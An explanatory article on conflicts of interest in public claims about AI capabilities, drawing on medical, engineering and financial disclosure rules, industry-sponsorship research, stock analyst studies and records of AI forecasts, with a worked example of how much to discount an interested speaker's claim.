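# Conflict of interest disclosure in public claims about AI capabilities

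## What is a conflict of interest in a claim about what AI can do?

A person has a conflict of interest when their other interests could make their judgment on a matter less reliable. A doctor who prescribes a drug and owns shares in its maker has one. So does a judge whose brother is suing in her court. The same idea applies to people who make capability claims, which are public statements about what an AI system can or cannot do, or will be able to do by some date. Many of these people work for or own part of the companies that build the systems, or rely on those companies for research money or early access to new models. Legislators, investors and employers act on these claims, often with no means of checking them.

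The term "conflict of interest" is fairly new. Davis and Johnston (2009), in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, trace its present sense to a 1949 American court case and found no entry for it in an ordinary English dictionary before 1971. Professional codes of ethics adopted it in the 1970s. People who make claims about AI capabilities don't share a single profession or code of ethics, so the definitions have to come from other fields, mostly medicine, law and engineering.

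### A situation, not an offense

The philosopher Michael Davis set out what he calls the standard view of conflict of interest in a 2001 book he edited with Andrew Stark. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) quotes a version in which a person has a conflict of interest when they are in a relationship that requires them to exercise judgment on someone else's behalf and they have an interest that tends to interfere with that judgment. "Interest" here includes "any influence, loyalty, concern, emotion" or other feature of the situation that makes the person less reliable than usual.

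*The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (Thompson, 2009) distinguishes between primary and secondary interests. The primary interest is the purpose of the professional activity, such as the health of patients or the quality of research. Secondary interests are the other things the professional wants, chiefly money, but also promotion, recognition and favors for friends. A conflict exists when people can reasonably believe, from experience of similar cases, that a secondary interest is likely to influence the professional's judgment too much. In a claim about what AI can do, the primary interest is an accurate account of the system. The speaker's salary and shares are secondary interests, and there is nothing wrong with having them.

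Davis's definition is hard to apply to AI because it requires a relationship, and it is unclear whether a chief executive who posts about a new model exercises judgment on behalf of whoever reads the post. A National Society of Professional Engineers rule avoids this problem by barring engineers from making public technical statements that an interested party paid for or inspired, unless they name that party and reveal any interest of their own. Davis and Johnston justify the rule on the grounds that the public depends on engineers much as a patient depends on a doctor. An engineer may speak for an employer, but may not present that as independent judgment. Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, likewise argues for defining conflicts in the broadest terms, by their threat to good judgment. The broad definition suits capability claims better, since most readers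 have no formal relationship with the people they rely on.

Under all of these definitions, a person can have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* treat a conflict as existing whether or not the interest influences the person. If it does distort their judgment, that is a different and worse problem, perhaps scientific misconduct. People still take offense, and they usually protest that they would never let money sway them. Thompson answers that outsiders cannot see motives and that decision makers are not always aware of their own.

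A better objection is "judge my results, not my finances." This has some force when both the model and the test are public, because anyone with the money can rerun the test. It has much less force when the model is unreleased or the claim is about 2030, because the people who need to act cannot check the result in time.

### Remedies other than disclosure

Disclosure means telling the audience about an interest, and it leaves the interest where it was. Other remedies change the situation itself:

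- Recusal keeps the person out of the work or decision that the interest bears on.
- Divestment means selling or giving up a financial stake.
- A cooling-off period is a required gap between working for a company and judging it, or the reverse.
- Prohibition rules out a role or an arrangement altogether, as when a committee writing guidelines on a drug may not include employees of the drug's maker.

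Thompson notes that prohibition can be partial. A scientist who holds the patent on a drug might be allowed to advise a trial of it on dosage but not to lead the trial. He also points out that the stronger remedies require disclosure, at least to someone in authority, because nobody can prohibit an interest they don't know about.

Why not stop at disclosure? The engineers' code gives one answer. An engineer who serves on a public body must stay out of decisions about services that her own firm offers, even if she has disclosed everything. Davis and Johnston's explanation is that the disclosure goes to the agency, while the public, which bears the risk, can do little about it. Disclosure followed by consent prevents a betrayal of trust, in their account, but the judgment is no more independent than before. (Whether disclosure helps audiences in practice is a question for experiments.)

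The stronger remedies also have problems. Davis, in *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, considers a professor invited onto a committee that awards research money he wants to apply for. He could leave the room when his own proposal comes up, but that would tell everyone whose proposal it is, and he would still be judging his rivals' proposals. In AI, the main problem is lost knowledge, because the people who know an unreleased model best usually work for its developer. A rule that silenced them would remove some of the best-informed testimony. Thompson accepts that a conflicted expert must sometimes take part, provided that somebody independent oversees them. Otherwise, he warns, managing the conflict "turns into simply permitting" it.

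### Kinds of claim

A conflict of interest is more serious when the person has more latitude in making a judgment, and also when no one reviews that judgment afterward, according to Thompson and the National Academies, who list these among other factors. Capability claims differ a good deal in both respects.

A developer can improve its reported score without falsifying anything by choosing which result to publish, even on a benchmark, which seems to leave the least latitude. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare AI models, and often a program marks the answers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) recounts a finding by Singh and colleagues that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before releasing Llama 4. In their simulations, trying 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points.

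Someone also chooses what to say about the score. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examine GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. They conclude that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions of that level in biology, physics and chemistry. It gives much weaker support to claims about other sciences, and largely fails to support the claim that the model has general graduate-level reasoning. Even if nobody disputes the score, a person's interests can influence which of these claims they make.

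Risk evaluations test whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone break into computer networks, and whether its safeguards hold. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe that frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general models, hold the data, logs and model access that testers need. The companies therefore largely determine what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, and how much of the result the public sees.

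Forecasts leave even more room for a speaker's interests to influence the claim. Nobody can check a forecast until its date arrives, and by then the speaker may have sold their shares or changed jobs. If the forecast is vague enough, nobody can ever check it.

Claims about what AI cannot do can also serve the interests of the people making them, even though they can seem cautious. A model's failure on a task is only weak evidence of inability if the tester did not try hard, since better instructions, better tools or more computing time might have let it succeed. A developer that wants to show its model is harmless therefore benefits from giving up early, as does a critic who wants to show that the model cannot reason.

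### Kinds of interest

Money is the obvious interest. Employees have salaries and may also have equity, which means ownership in a company and includes options and promised stock. Investors hold positions through funds, and academics depend on grants. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) adds consulting work, job offers and researchers' own start-ups. Equity in a small company deserves particular attention. According to the National Academies, a single clinical trial can multiply the value of a biotechnology stake or wipe it out. A striking demonstration could plausibly do the same for a stake in a young AI company.

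Some payments are made in goods or services instead of money. *IBIB* (2026), a benchmark of business AI systems written by employees of the software company Iterate.ai, states that no vendor gave them research credits, discounted access, free use of models or early access. Ruling these out is useful because computing is expensive, and early access lets a researcher publish before everyone else, which gives her a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

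An evaluator can also have several conflicts of interest at once. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, invents a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organization. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluation organization. While the brother is testing the company's model, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to match what he gave up. He also worries that the company won't invite him to test again if his report is unfavorable. The case is a caricature, but it shows how family, a donor, a future job and future access can all influence one report, even when the evaluator formally owns no shares in the company.

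Reputation and prior public commitments can also create conflicts of interest. A researcher who has argued for ten years that a method leads nowhere has something to lose when it works. Formal rules tend to leave out this kind of interest and focus on money. Thompson defends that choice, arguing that money is no more corrupting than other interests but is easier to measure and to regulate fairly. A statement of "no financial conflicts" therefore covers only some of the relevant interests.

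### The bias has no fixed direction

A financial interest in AI can push claims about what AI can do either up or down. A company raising capital gains if investors overestimate its models. But if a regulator could delay the release of a model that is good at hacking, the same company gains by understating what that model can do. Bosten and Kleinberg similarly argue that overstating certainty can make a company look more credible, while overstating doubt can protect its interests.

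A change in who pays, or how, can reverse a bias. *Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions* (2004), a review essay on the Davis and Stark book, cites the philosopher Michael Bayles's point that doctors paid for each treatment have a reason to treat too much, while doctors paid a flat fee have a reason to treat too little. Similarly, an evaluator who depends on developers' fees has a reason to find little danger, while one who depends on donations from people worried about AI has a reason to find a lot.

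Many people gain from low estimates of what AI can do. Competitors do, so it matters that *IBIB* ranks eleven systems from other companies, several of them sold by Iterate.ai's rivals, and discloses this. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, gain from news that AI disappoints. A writer whose book sales and speaking fees depend on AI being overrated has a stake in low estimates, while someone who has spent a career warning of AI's power has a stake in high ones. Dislike also counts under the review essay's definition, which covers a wish to thwart someone's interests as well as a wish to promote them.

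A person with a clear incentive may still overcorrect for it. Davis's professor might favor his own proposal, or he might "bend over backward to be fair" and go too easy on his rivals. "Even you cannot know whose interest you will in fact serve," Davis tells him. Sincerity isn't much of a guide either. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) report in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* that affiliation with an interested party affects people's private judgments as well as their public statements.

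### How much to discount: an invented example

In this made-up example, a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has a certain capability. Then a speaker announces that it does.

The first speaker is disinterested and asserts the capability 90% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it is not. In 1,000 cases like this one, the capability is real in 300, and the speaker asserts it in 270 of them. It is absent in the other 700, and the speaker asserts it in 70 of those. So 270 of the speaker's 340 assertions are correct, and hearing one should raise the reader's belief from 30% to 79%.

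If the speaker has a stake in the answer being yes, she might still assert the capability 90% of the time when it is real, but also 45% of the time when it is not, perhaps because she reads every doubtful result generously. She then makes the same 270 correct assertions, along with 315 mistaken ones, so belief should rise only to 270 out of 585, or 46%.

The general rule is to multiply the prior odds that a claim is true by the ratio of how often the speaker would make it if it were true to how often they would make it if it were false. The odds start at 3 to 7. The disinterested speaker's claim multiplies them by nine, and the interested speaker's claim multiplies them by two.

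A reader who overlooks the interest ends up at 79% when the evidence supports 46%. Dismissing the interested speaker altogether leaves the reader at 30%, which is also wrong because her claim is still evidence, though weaker.

The interested speaker might instead say that the model does *not* have the capability. On the same numbers, and assuming she always says one thing or the other, she denies it in 30 of the 300 cases where the model has the capability and 385 of the 700 where it doesn't. After a denial, the probability that the model has the capability falls to 30 out of 415, about 7%. Her denial divides the odds by five and a half, while her "yes" only doubled them, so a statement against her interest is much stronger evidence than one in its favor.

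An interested speaker's denial does not automatically count for more than a neutral person's, though. The disinterested speaker's denial would lower the reader's belief slightly further, to just under 5%. The interested speaker's denial would count for more only if her stake also made her very reluctant to say no when the true answer is yes. If she asserted 99% of real capabilities, her denial would leave the reader's belief below 1%. People who give special weight to admissions are assuming something like this, and the assumption is often reasonable.

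The reader also has to judge correctly whether a claim serves the speaker's interest or goes against it. A company that says its own model is dangerously good at hacking may invite regulation, but it may also impress customers. Whether the warning goes against the company's interest depends on which of these matters more to it, and outsiders may not know.

No one publishes the 45% either. Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, described the problem to The Carlat Report after his journal had run a piece on diet pills co-written by a consultant to a pill's maker. Even when you know somebody has a financial conflict, he said, "you don't know how to interpret it." A disclosure can name the interest, but readers need evidence about how people with that kind of interest behave to judge how much to discount the claim.

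## Do financial interests change what people report?

The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have compared trials by who paid for them. The standard reference is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an international organization that pools medical evidence. The review combined 75 papers on drugs and medical devices, which together compare more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

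The reviewers reported most differences as risk ratios. Their ratio of 1.27 for favorable results means they were 27% more common when the manufacturer paid. If half of independently funded trials favored a drug, about 64% of manufacturer-funded trials would.

| What the reviewers compared | Risk ratio, industry against other funding (95% interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
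| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |

The harms figure is too uncertain to use. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for whether products work and low for conclusions.

The usual measures of trial quality do not explain the gap. Industry trials were no worse at randomizing patients or keeping track of them, and they were better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who is getting the drug). The reviewers conclude that sponsorship "leads to" more favorable findings, which is a strong phrase for this kind of evidence, because companies may simply be good at picking drugs that work and dropping the weak ones early. But that would not easily explain the last row of the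 table, which compares each trial's conclusions with its own results. The quality of the drug shouldn't affect that comparison, and conclusions still matched results less often in industry trials, although only six papers measured this.

Funding usually goes to an institution, while a consulting fee goes to a person. Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (2017). They took a random sample of 195 drug trials published in 2013 and searched five sources for payments, shares, jobs or patents that linked the first and last authors to the drug's manufacturer. Results were positive in 103 of the 132 trials with ties (78%) and in 33 of the 63 trials without them (52%).

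That works out to an odds ratio of 3.2, which reflects success rates of 78% and 52%, not three times as many successes. The ratio was 3.6 after the researchers adjusted for industry funding, and 3.4 after they also adjusted for sample size, trial phase, comparator and other design features. They say that a cross-sectional study like this can't establish cause. They also found ties for 34 investigators who had not reported them in the paper, although the journal gave them the chance.

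Other studies of personal ties disagree with one another. Lundh and Bero (2017) suggest in *The ties that bind* that this is partly because investigators with ties often run trials that industry also funds. In the Ahn sample, 84% of industry-funded trials had an investigator with ties, compared with 31% of other trials. When the analysis included both ties and funding, industry funding no longer predicted favorable results. Lundh found this unexpected, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Investigators' financial ties come under close scrutiny*. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* reviewed 178 trials of hand surgery and found no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that favored the funder.

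Nutrition research shows a much larger gap. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and juice. The odds of a favorable finding were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer paid for the work. None of the 16 intervention studies that industry fully funded had an unfavorable result, while seven of the other 19 did. The effect differs so much between fields that readers can't use the estimate from medicine to decide how much to discount claims about AI.

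### How bias gets in

A sponsor can influence a trial's results without anyone inventing data. It chooses which questions to fund and can avoid those whose answers might hurt sales. It also influences the comparator, which is what the new drug is tested against. A drug will usually look better against a placebo than against the best existing treatment. The current reporting guideline for trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, asks authors to disclose conflicts partly so that readers can judge the choice of comparator and of eligible patients.

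Analysis also leaves room for financial interests to affect what researchers report. A trial that measures several outcomes has several chances to succeed, and Ahn and colleagues counted a trial as positive if any one of its main outcomes came out well. They also cite a 2002 survey of 3,247 National Institutes of Health scientists, in which 15.5% admitted changing a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funder.

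The mismatch between results and conclusions arises next, when the authors choose their words. Finally, somebody decides whether to publish. If companies withhold failed trials, the published ones will look favorable even when every author was scrupulous. Ahn and colleagues think this might explain part of their result, but they note that small university trials also go unpublished, so the size of the effect is unknown.

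Much of the bias may arise before the analysis. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry sponsors. Results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. The gap was smaller between trials where only company employees analyzed the data (93%) and other trials (87%), and it could be due to chance.

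### Stock analysts

Advice is easier to judge in finance than in medicine, because people can eventually check it against share prices. When a company first sells shares to the public, it pays an investment bank to underwrite the sale. The bank's analysts may then recommend those shares to investors.

*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) studied companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Shares with buy recommendations from underwriters' analysts did worse than shares with buy recommendations from other analysts. Banks' recommendations of their own clients also did worse than the same banks' recommendations of other companies, so the gap did not arise because underwriters employ worse analysts. It could still arise because companies hire the bank whose analyst already likes them most.

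*Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations* (Lin and McNichols, 1998) found that the bias depended on the type of claim. Underwriters' analysts gave more favorable recommendations and predicted faster long-term growth than unaffiliated analysts did, but their earnings forecasts were generally no higher. A bad earnings forecast embarrasses the analyst within months, when the company reports its earnings, while an error in a growth forecast takes years to show.

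Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007) compared recommendations from investment banks and independent research firms from 1996 to 2003. The independent firms' buy recommendations outperformed the banks' by almost eight percentage points a year, but the banks' hold and sell recommendations did better by about four and a half points. We would expect this pattern if statements against a speaker's interest were more informative than statements in its favor.

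### AI research

No published study appears to isolate the effect of a financial tie on an AI paper's results or conclusions. Bosten and Kleinberg count industry affiliations in language-processing research, but their evidence that such ties matter comes from medicine and nutrition. They suggest comparing researchers' work before and after joining a company. That would hold talent constant, though researchers who move to industry also get more computing power and new topics.

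A favorable result is also harder to define in AI. A drug trial usually gives a yes-or-no answer about somebody's product, whereas machine-learning researchers often test methods they invented themselves. Professors want their methods to win about as much as companies do.

Some evidence concerns which questions researchers choose to study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, published from January 2020 to March 2025 by authors at five leading companies and six American universities. The researchers searched titles and abstracts for terms linked to high-risk uses and problems, such as medicine, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. They conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks that arise once a product is in use.

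Their numbers are less dramatic. These topics account for 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities', so neither group studies them much. Companies actually devote a slightly larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall, at 16% against 12%. Dividing the counts for individual topics by each group's total output gives a mixed picture:

| Topic | Share of company papers | Share of university papers |
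|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Medical settings | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and similar behavior | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 1.6% | 0.8% |

Companies write about hallucinations twice as often, though hallucinations would be an obvious subject to avoid if they were avoiding embarrassing ones. But they also have to fix hallucinations to sell the product. Some of these shares are based on fewer than ten papers. The count also leaves out system cards (the documents companies publish with a model to report their capability and safety tests), some of which discuss persuasion. It can't include work that companies keep to themselves, either. Strauss and colleagues see signs that Google DeepMind published much less in 2024 than in 2023, perhaps for competitive reasons.

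The difference is clearer in research on ethics and bias, which appears far more in the universities' cited work than in the companies'. The authors blame commercial incentives and a long-standing belief among some researchers that advanced AI could be catastrophic, which isn't a financial interest. All four authors belong to the AI Disclosures Project, so they have a stake in the question too.

Older data also don't show companies avoiding awkward topics. In conference papers from 2015 to 2019, Hagendorff and Meding found that industry authors wrote about social impact at least as much as academics did, and took up fashionable technical subjects about two years earlier. These comparisons show only what a company's researchers chose to work on, not whether its results are slanted.

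### Selection and inside knowledge

People with a stake in a company may speak well of it even though the money never changed their minds, because companies hire and fund people who already agree with them. Suppose that 50 of 100 researchers expect rapid progress in AI, and a company hires 20 of those 50 and nobody else. All of its employees now expect rapid progress, compared with 30 of the other 80 researchers (38%), though nobody has changed their opinion.

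Selection and influence call for different remedies. If the cause is selection, making an employee sell her shares won't change her views, and it would be unfair to treat her as less sincere. The public still gets a skewed picture because the company's believers have bigger budgets and better access than the doubters, and the remedy for that is to fund people outside the company.

Insiders may also be right more often. Ahn and colleagues note that drug companies naturally seek out experts, and people inside an AI company see models months before anyone else. Many forecasts have now reached their target dates, which gives a rare chance to check whether insiders are more accurate.

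### The record of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders, the group with the most money at stake, were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that a reader would have predicted well by expecting what the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

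Some expert forecasts greatly underestimated AI. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a major open mathematics problem until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions, in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important problems. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave AI only a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Most of that panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact by spring 2026.

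Company leaders' forecasts did well, which makes them harder to dismiss as salesmanship, but this doesn't show that the leaders' shares had no effect on what they predicted. Someone with a reason to predict fast progress will look accurate whenever progress is fast, whatever they know. The forecasts also cover a single eighteen-month period, and their outcomes tend to be correlated, so they provide much less evidence than their number suggests. *AI 2027*, a scenario by forecasters outside the companies, also did well, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted, so people could reach the aggressive forecast without a company salary.

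The ranking also depends on which forecasts are included. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was close on most benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected 40% and the best model reached 40.7%. They missed badly only on a hacking benchmark, where they again predicted too little progress, this time by 20 points. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which was too optimistic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted systems better than almost all humans at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and that period has not ended.

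Skeptics also have a mixed record. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* scores him as correct. But Todd recounts that when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted AI's advances in mathematics, Marcus called it "pure fantasy." Todd has his own reputation at stake, because he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, but he marks his own forecasts as too slow.

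*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic survey, reports that 91% of the company's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. A Korean summary of the survey on the PyTorchKR forum (2026) gives the samples as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, and says the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now.

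So the disagreement is about the future, which nobody can check yet. Stock analysts with a conflict of interest likewise agreed with their rivals about next quarter's earnings but not about long-term growth. Employees have money at stake in Anthropic, which *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes as a public company worth a trillion dollars. But better information could produce the same pattern, since knowing about unreleased models helps most with predicting the next few years.

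Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff say that it cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of US adults. Experience with AI could also produce this gap. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Hiring alone could produce a gap of this size, as in the invented example of the 100 researchers.

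The survey can't separate these explanations, and it won't show who is right until 2030. If it also recorded shareholdings, researchers could compare employees who have a lot at stake with colleagues who see the same models but have little at stake. That comparison would still be imperfect, because employees with the most shares tend to have joined earliest, and they may have joined because of views they already held.

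## What do science and finance require people to disclose?

Anthropic's survey did not record which employees held the company's shares. A medical journal would ask its authors about such holdings, and an American brokerage must publicly disclose those of its stock analysts. The rules that science and finance have developed over decades differ in what counts as an interest and how far back to look, but most of all in who is told. Some require disclosure to the reader, some only to the speaker's employer, and the strictest forbid the interest altogether.

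### Scientific journals

The standard disclosure form in medicine comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Its member journals require the form, and many others use it. ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest* applies to every type of article, including opinion pieces. Authors list their employers, consulting work, shares and options, patents, speaking fees and paid expert testimony, and the journal publishes what they declare. Reviewers and editors also have to disclose their interests, and should withdraw from a paper if they might be biased. The committee accepts that rivalries and intellectual beliefs can create conflicts, but calls financial relationships "the most easily identifiable."

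The ICMJE form sets no minimum amount. An earlier version, ICMJE (2020), asked authors to disclose financial relationships "regardless of amount of compensation" over the 36 months before publication. ACNR, a neurology journal, copies the newer wording in its *Author Disclosure*, which keeps the 36-month period for most items but asks for all support for the work itself, with no time limit.

It also tells authors to think broadly about which companies are relevant. Someone writing about how common high blood pressure is should declare any ties to makers of blood pressure drugs, even if the article mentions no drug. By the same logic, an author who praises one company's coding model would declare consulting fees from its competitors.

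Articles must also explain what part the sponsor played in designing the study, analyzing the data and writing the paper, and whether the authors had access to the data. This is useful because the evidence on drug trials suggests that much of a sponsor's influence comes before anyone analyzes a result. The committee treats deliberate omissions from the form as misconduct, but it can't fine anyone, so any punishment is up to the journal and the author's employer.

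*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) requires authors to disclose competing interests from the past 48 months, according to the current policy that Bak-Coleman quotes. An author who stopped consulting for an AI company 40 months ago would have to declare that work to PNAS but could leave it off the ICMJE form.

The January 2022 version of PNAS's *Editorial and Journal Policies* extends disclosure to interests held by a spouse, domestic partner or dependent child. It is looser about amounts than the ICMJE form, since it mentions only "substantive" ownership of stock and leaves authors to decide what others might reasonably see as an influence. It suggests they ask whether the interest would embarrass them if it came out after publication. PNAS can ban people from publishing in the journal if they deliberately or recklessly hide an interest. It also bars editors and reviewers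 from handling a paper by anyone they have written with, supervised or studied under in the past 48 months.

### Government grants

A researcher working on a grant from the US Public Health Service, whose agencies include the National Institutes of Health, has to tell her university, rather than her readers, about "significant financial interests" related to her work. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Financial Conflict of Interest Rules and Biomedical Research* reports that 11 funding agencies apply this rule.

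Code of Federal Regulations' *42 CFR 50.603* (2018) counts a researcher's financial interest in a listed company as significant if the past 12 months of payments plus the current value of any shares exceed $5,000. Suppose a professor earned $3,000 from a listed company last year and owns $2,500 of its shares. Each amount is under the limit, but they total $5,500, so she must report them. The total also includes her spouse's and dependent children's interests. If the company is private, she must report any equity at all.

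The earlier rule set a higher limit, exempting holdings worth up to $10,000 if they were no more than 5% of the company (Federal Register, 2011).

The university decides whether an interest is a conflict and what to do about it. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* (2025) says that MIT can often work with the researcher so that the project continues, but that "some conflicts must be eliminated." A university might ask a researcher to sell her shares in a company or have someone else analyze the data. A journal that only publishes a footnote about the conflict can't require either step. But readers of the paper may never learn of the arrangement, because universities have to tell the public about senior researchers' conflicts only when someone asks.

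If a researcher fails to disclose a conflict, the university has to review the affected work for bias, and the agency can suspend the grant. The rule doesn't cover the university's own investments, so a university that owns part of a start-up can oversee a professor who is testing the start-up's product. The rule also excludes the salary the university pays, according to the University of Kentucky's *PHS Policy*.

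### Checking whether people tell the truth

Journals and universities mostly rely on people to report their own conflicts of interest, but in American medicine outsiders can check what they report. Since 2013, a federal law has required makers of drugs and medical devices to report what they pay doctors and teaching hospitals, and the government publishes the figures in a searchable database called Open Payments. The law now also covers payments to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other professionals. Before adjustment for inflation, companies must report single payments of $10 or more and smaller payments that total $100 or more in a year, and they can be fined up to $100,000 for knowingly leaving out a payment.

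Companies, rather than the people they pay, must report payments to the database. Researchers can also use it to measure how well the older system of self-disclosure worked. In a 2018 study in *JAMA Oncology*, Cole Wayant and colleagues looked up 344 American oncologists who had written reports of drug trials. About a third had not fully disclosed payments from the trials' sponsors. Some omissions are probably innocent, since authors forget small payments, disagree about which ones are relevant and sometimes find errors in the database. But even if half were, a blank disclosure would be weak evidence that an author had no ties.

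The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, tightened their conflict-of-interest rules in 2017 after it emerged that committee members had not disclosed ties to industry (Taylor, *National Academies Revise Conflict-of-Interest Policy*). They began printing authors' conflicts in the reports themselves.

Public disclosure lists vary considerably in quality. The National Academy of Medicine's *Biases and Relevant Conflicts of Interest* covers a group that discusses emerging technology. One member declares a job at Microsoft and another declares shares in Nvidia and Google, but neither gives an amount, so a reader cannot tell whether the Nvidia shares are worth $500 or $5 million. A third names 12 life sciences companies that have supported him over the past five years. Seven people's statements are marked as forthcoming.

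AI has no database like Open Payments. If an academic says that she has taken no money from AI companies, a reader usually can't check.

### Letting experts speak but not vote

Treatment guidelines affect far more patients than a single paper does, so the organizations that write them often do more than require disclosure. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology produce guidelines together. The American Heart Association's *AHA/ACC RWI Procedures* (2025) (RWI means "relationships with industry") accepts that experts with industry ties can improve a guideline, as long as the two organizations manage those ties.

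According to Bak-Coleman, a tie to a company is relevant if the company makes the drug or device under discussion, or one that "competes for use with a product addressed in the document." A panelist with a relevant tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations it affects. The two organizations have usually counted ties from the 12 months before the writing starts.

The rule about competitors would be valuable in AI, because a rule covering only the company under review would not require an evaluator to disclose shares in a rival.

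NHLBI's *Guideline Executive Committee Policy for Managing Potential Conflicts of Interest* required members of the US government's heart disease panels to disclose any conflict aloud before they spoke. Someone with no tie to the matter oversaw the vote, and the panels recorded who had stepped aside.

The American Heart Association's *AHA/ACC Disclosure Policy* (2019) excluded everyone with relevant ties from the panels on preventing heart disease, which cover blood pressure, cholesterol and obesity. Its stated reason was that those guidelines could affect a large share of the population. Another reason may also have been that panelists who don't vote can still persuade those who do.

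### Stock analysts

Stock analysts have more in common with people who make capability claims than doctors do. They judge a company's prospects for an audience that lacks access to its internal information, and their employers often want the company's business.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American securities markets. Under its *Regulation AC* (2003), every research report that a brokerage publishes must include the analyst's certification that it reflects her personal views and a statement of whether any of her pay is related to those views. If it is, she must give the source, amount and purpose of the money and warn that it could have influenced her. The brokerage must also collect similar statements every quarter about analysts' interviews and conference appearances. If an analyst doesn't provide them, the brokerage must disclose this in her reports for 120 days.

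Lofchie, in *SEC Sanctions Research Analyst for Reg AC Certification Violation*, describes an analyst who broke the rule by keeping a "buy" rating on a company to protect his relationship with its managers, while saying in private that he should have downgraded it. The SEC suspended him for a year and fined him $100,000. Such cases seem to be rare. Compliance Week said when it covered the case that the regulation had been "extremely quiet" for 13 years.

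The certificate is limited because interests can also bias sincere judgments. An analyst who has talked herself into a "buy" rating can sign it honestly.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokerages under the SEC's supervision, has a much more detailed rule. FINRA's *2241. Research Analysts and Research Reports* requires a report to reveal, on the front page or through a prominent reference there:

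- any financial interest that the analyst or a member of her household has in the company's shares or debt, including options and bets against the company
- whether the brokerage owns 1% or more of a class of the company's shares
- whether the company has been a client in the past 12 months, and for what services
- whether the brokerage expects or wants to earn investment banking fees from the company in the next three months
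- any other material conflict that the analyst knows about or has reason to know about.

The thresholds produce odd results for very large companies. If a company is worth $1 trillion and has one class of shares, an analyst must disclose that her husband owns $500 of them, but her employer could own $9 billion without reaching 1%. The catch-all at the end of the list would probably cover a stake that size, but that depends on somebody deciding the stake is material. The rule also lets a firm withhold a disclosure that would reveal confidential information about a future banking deal.

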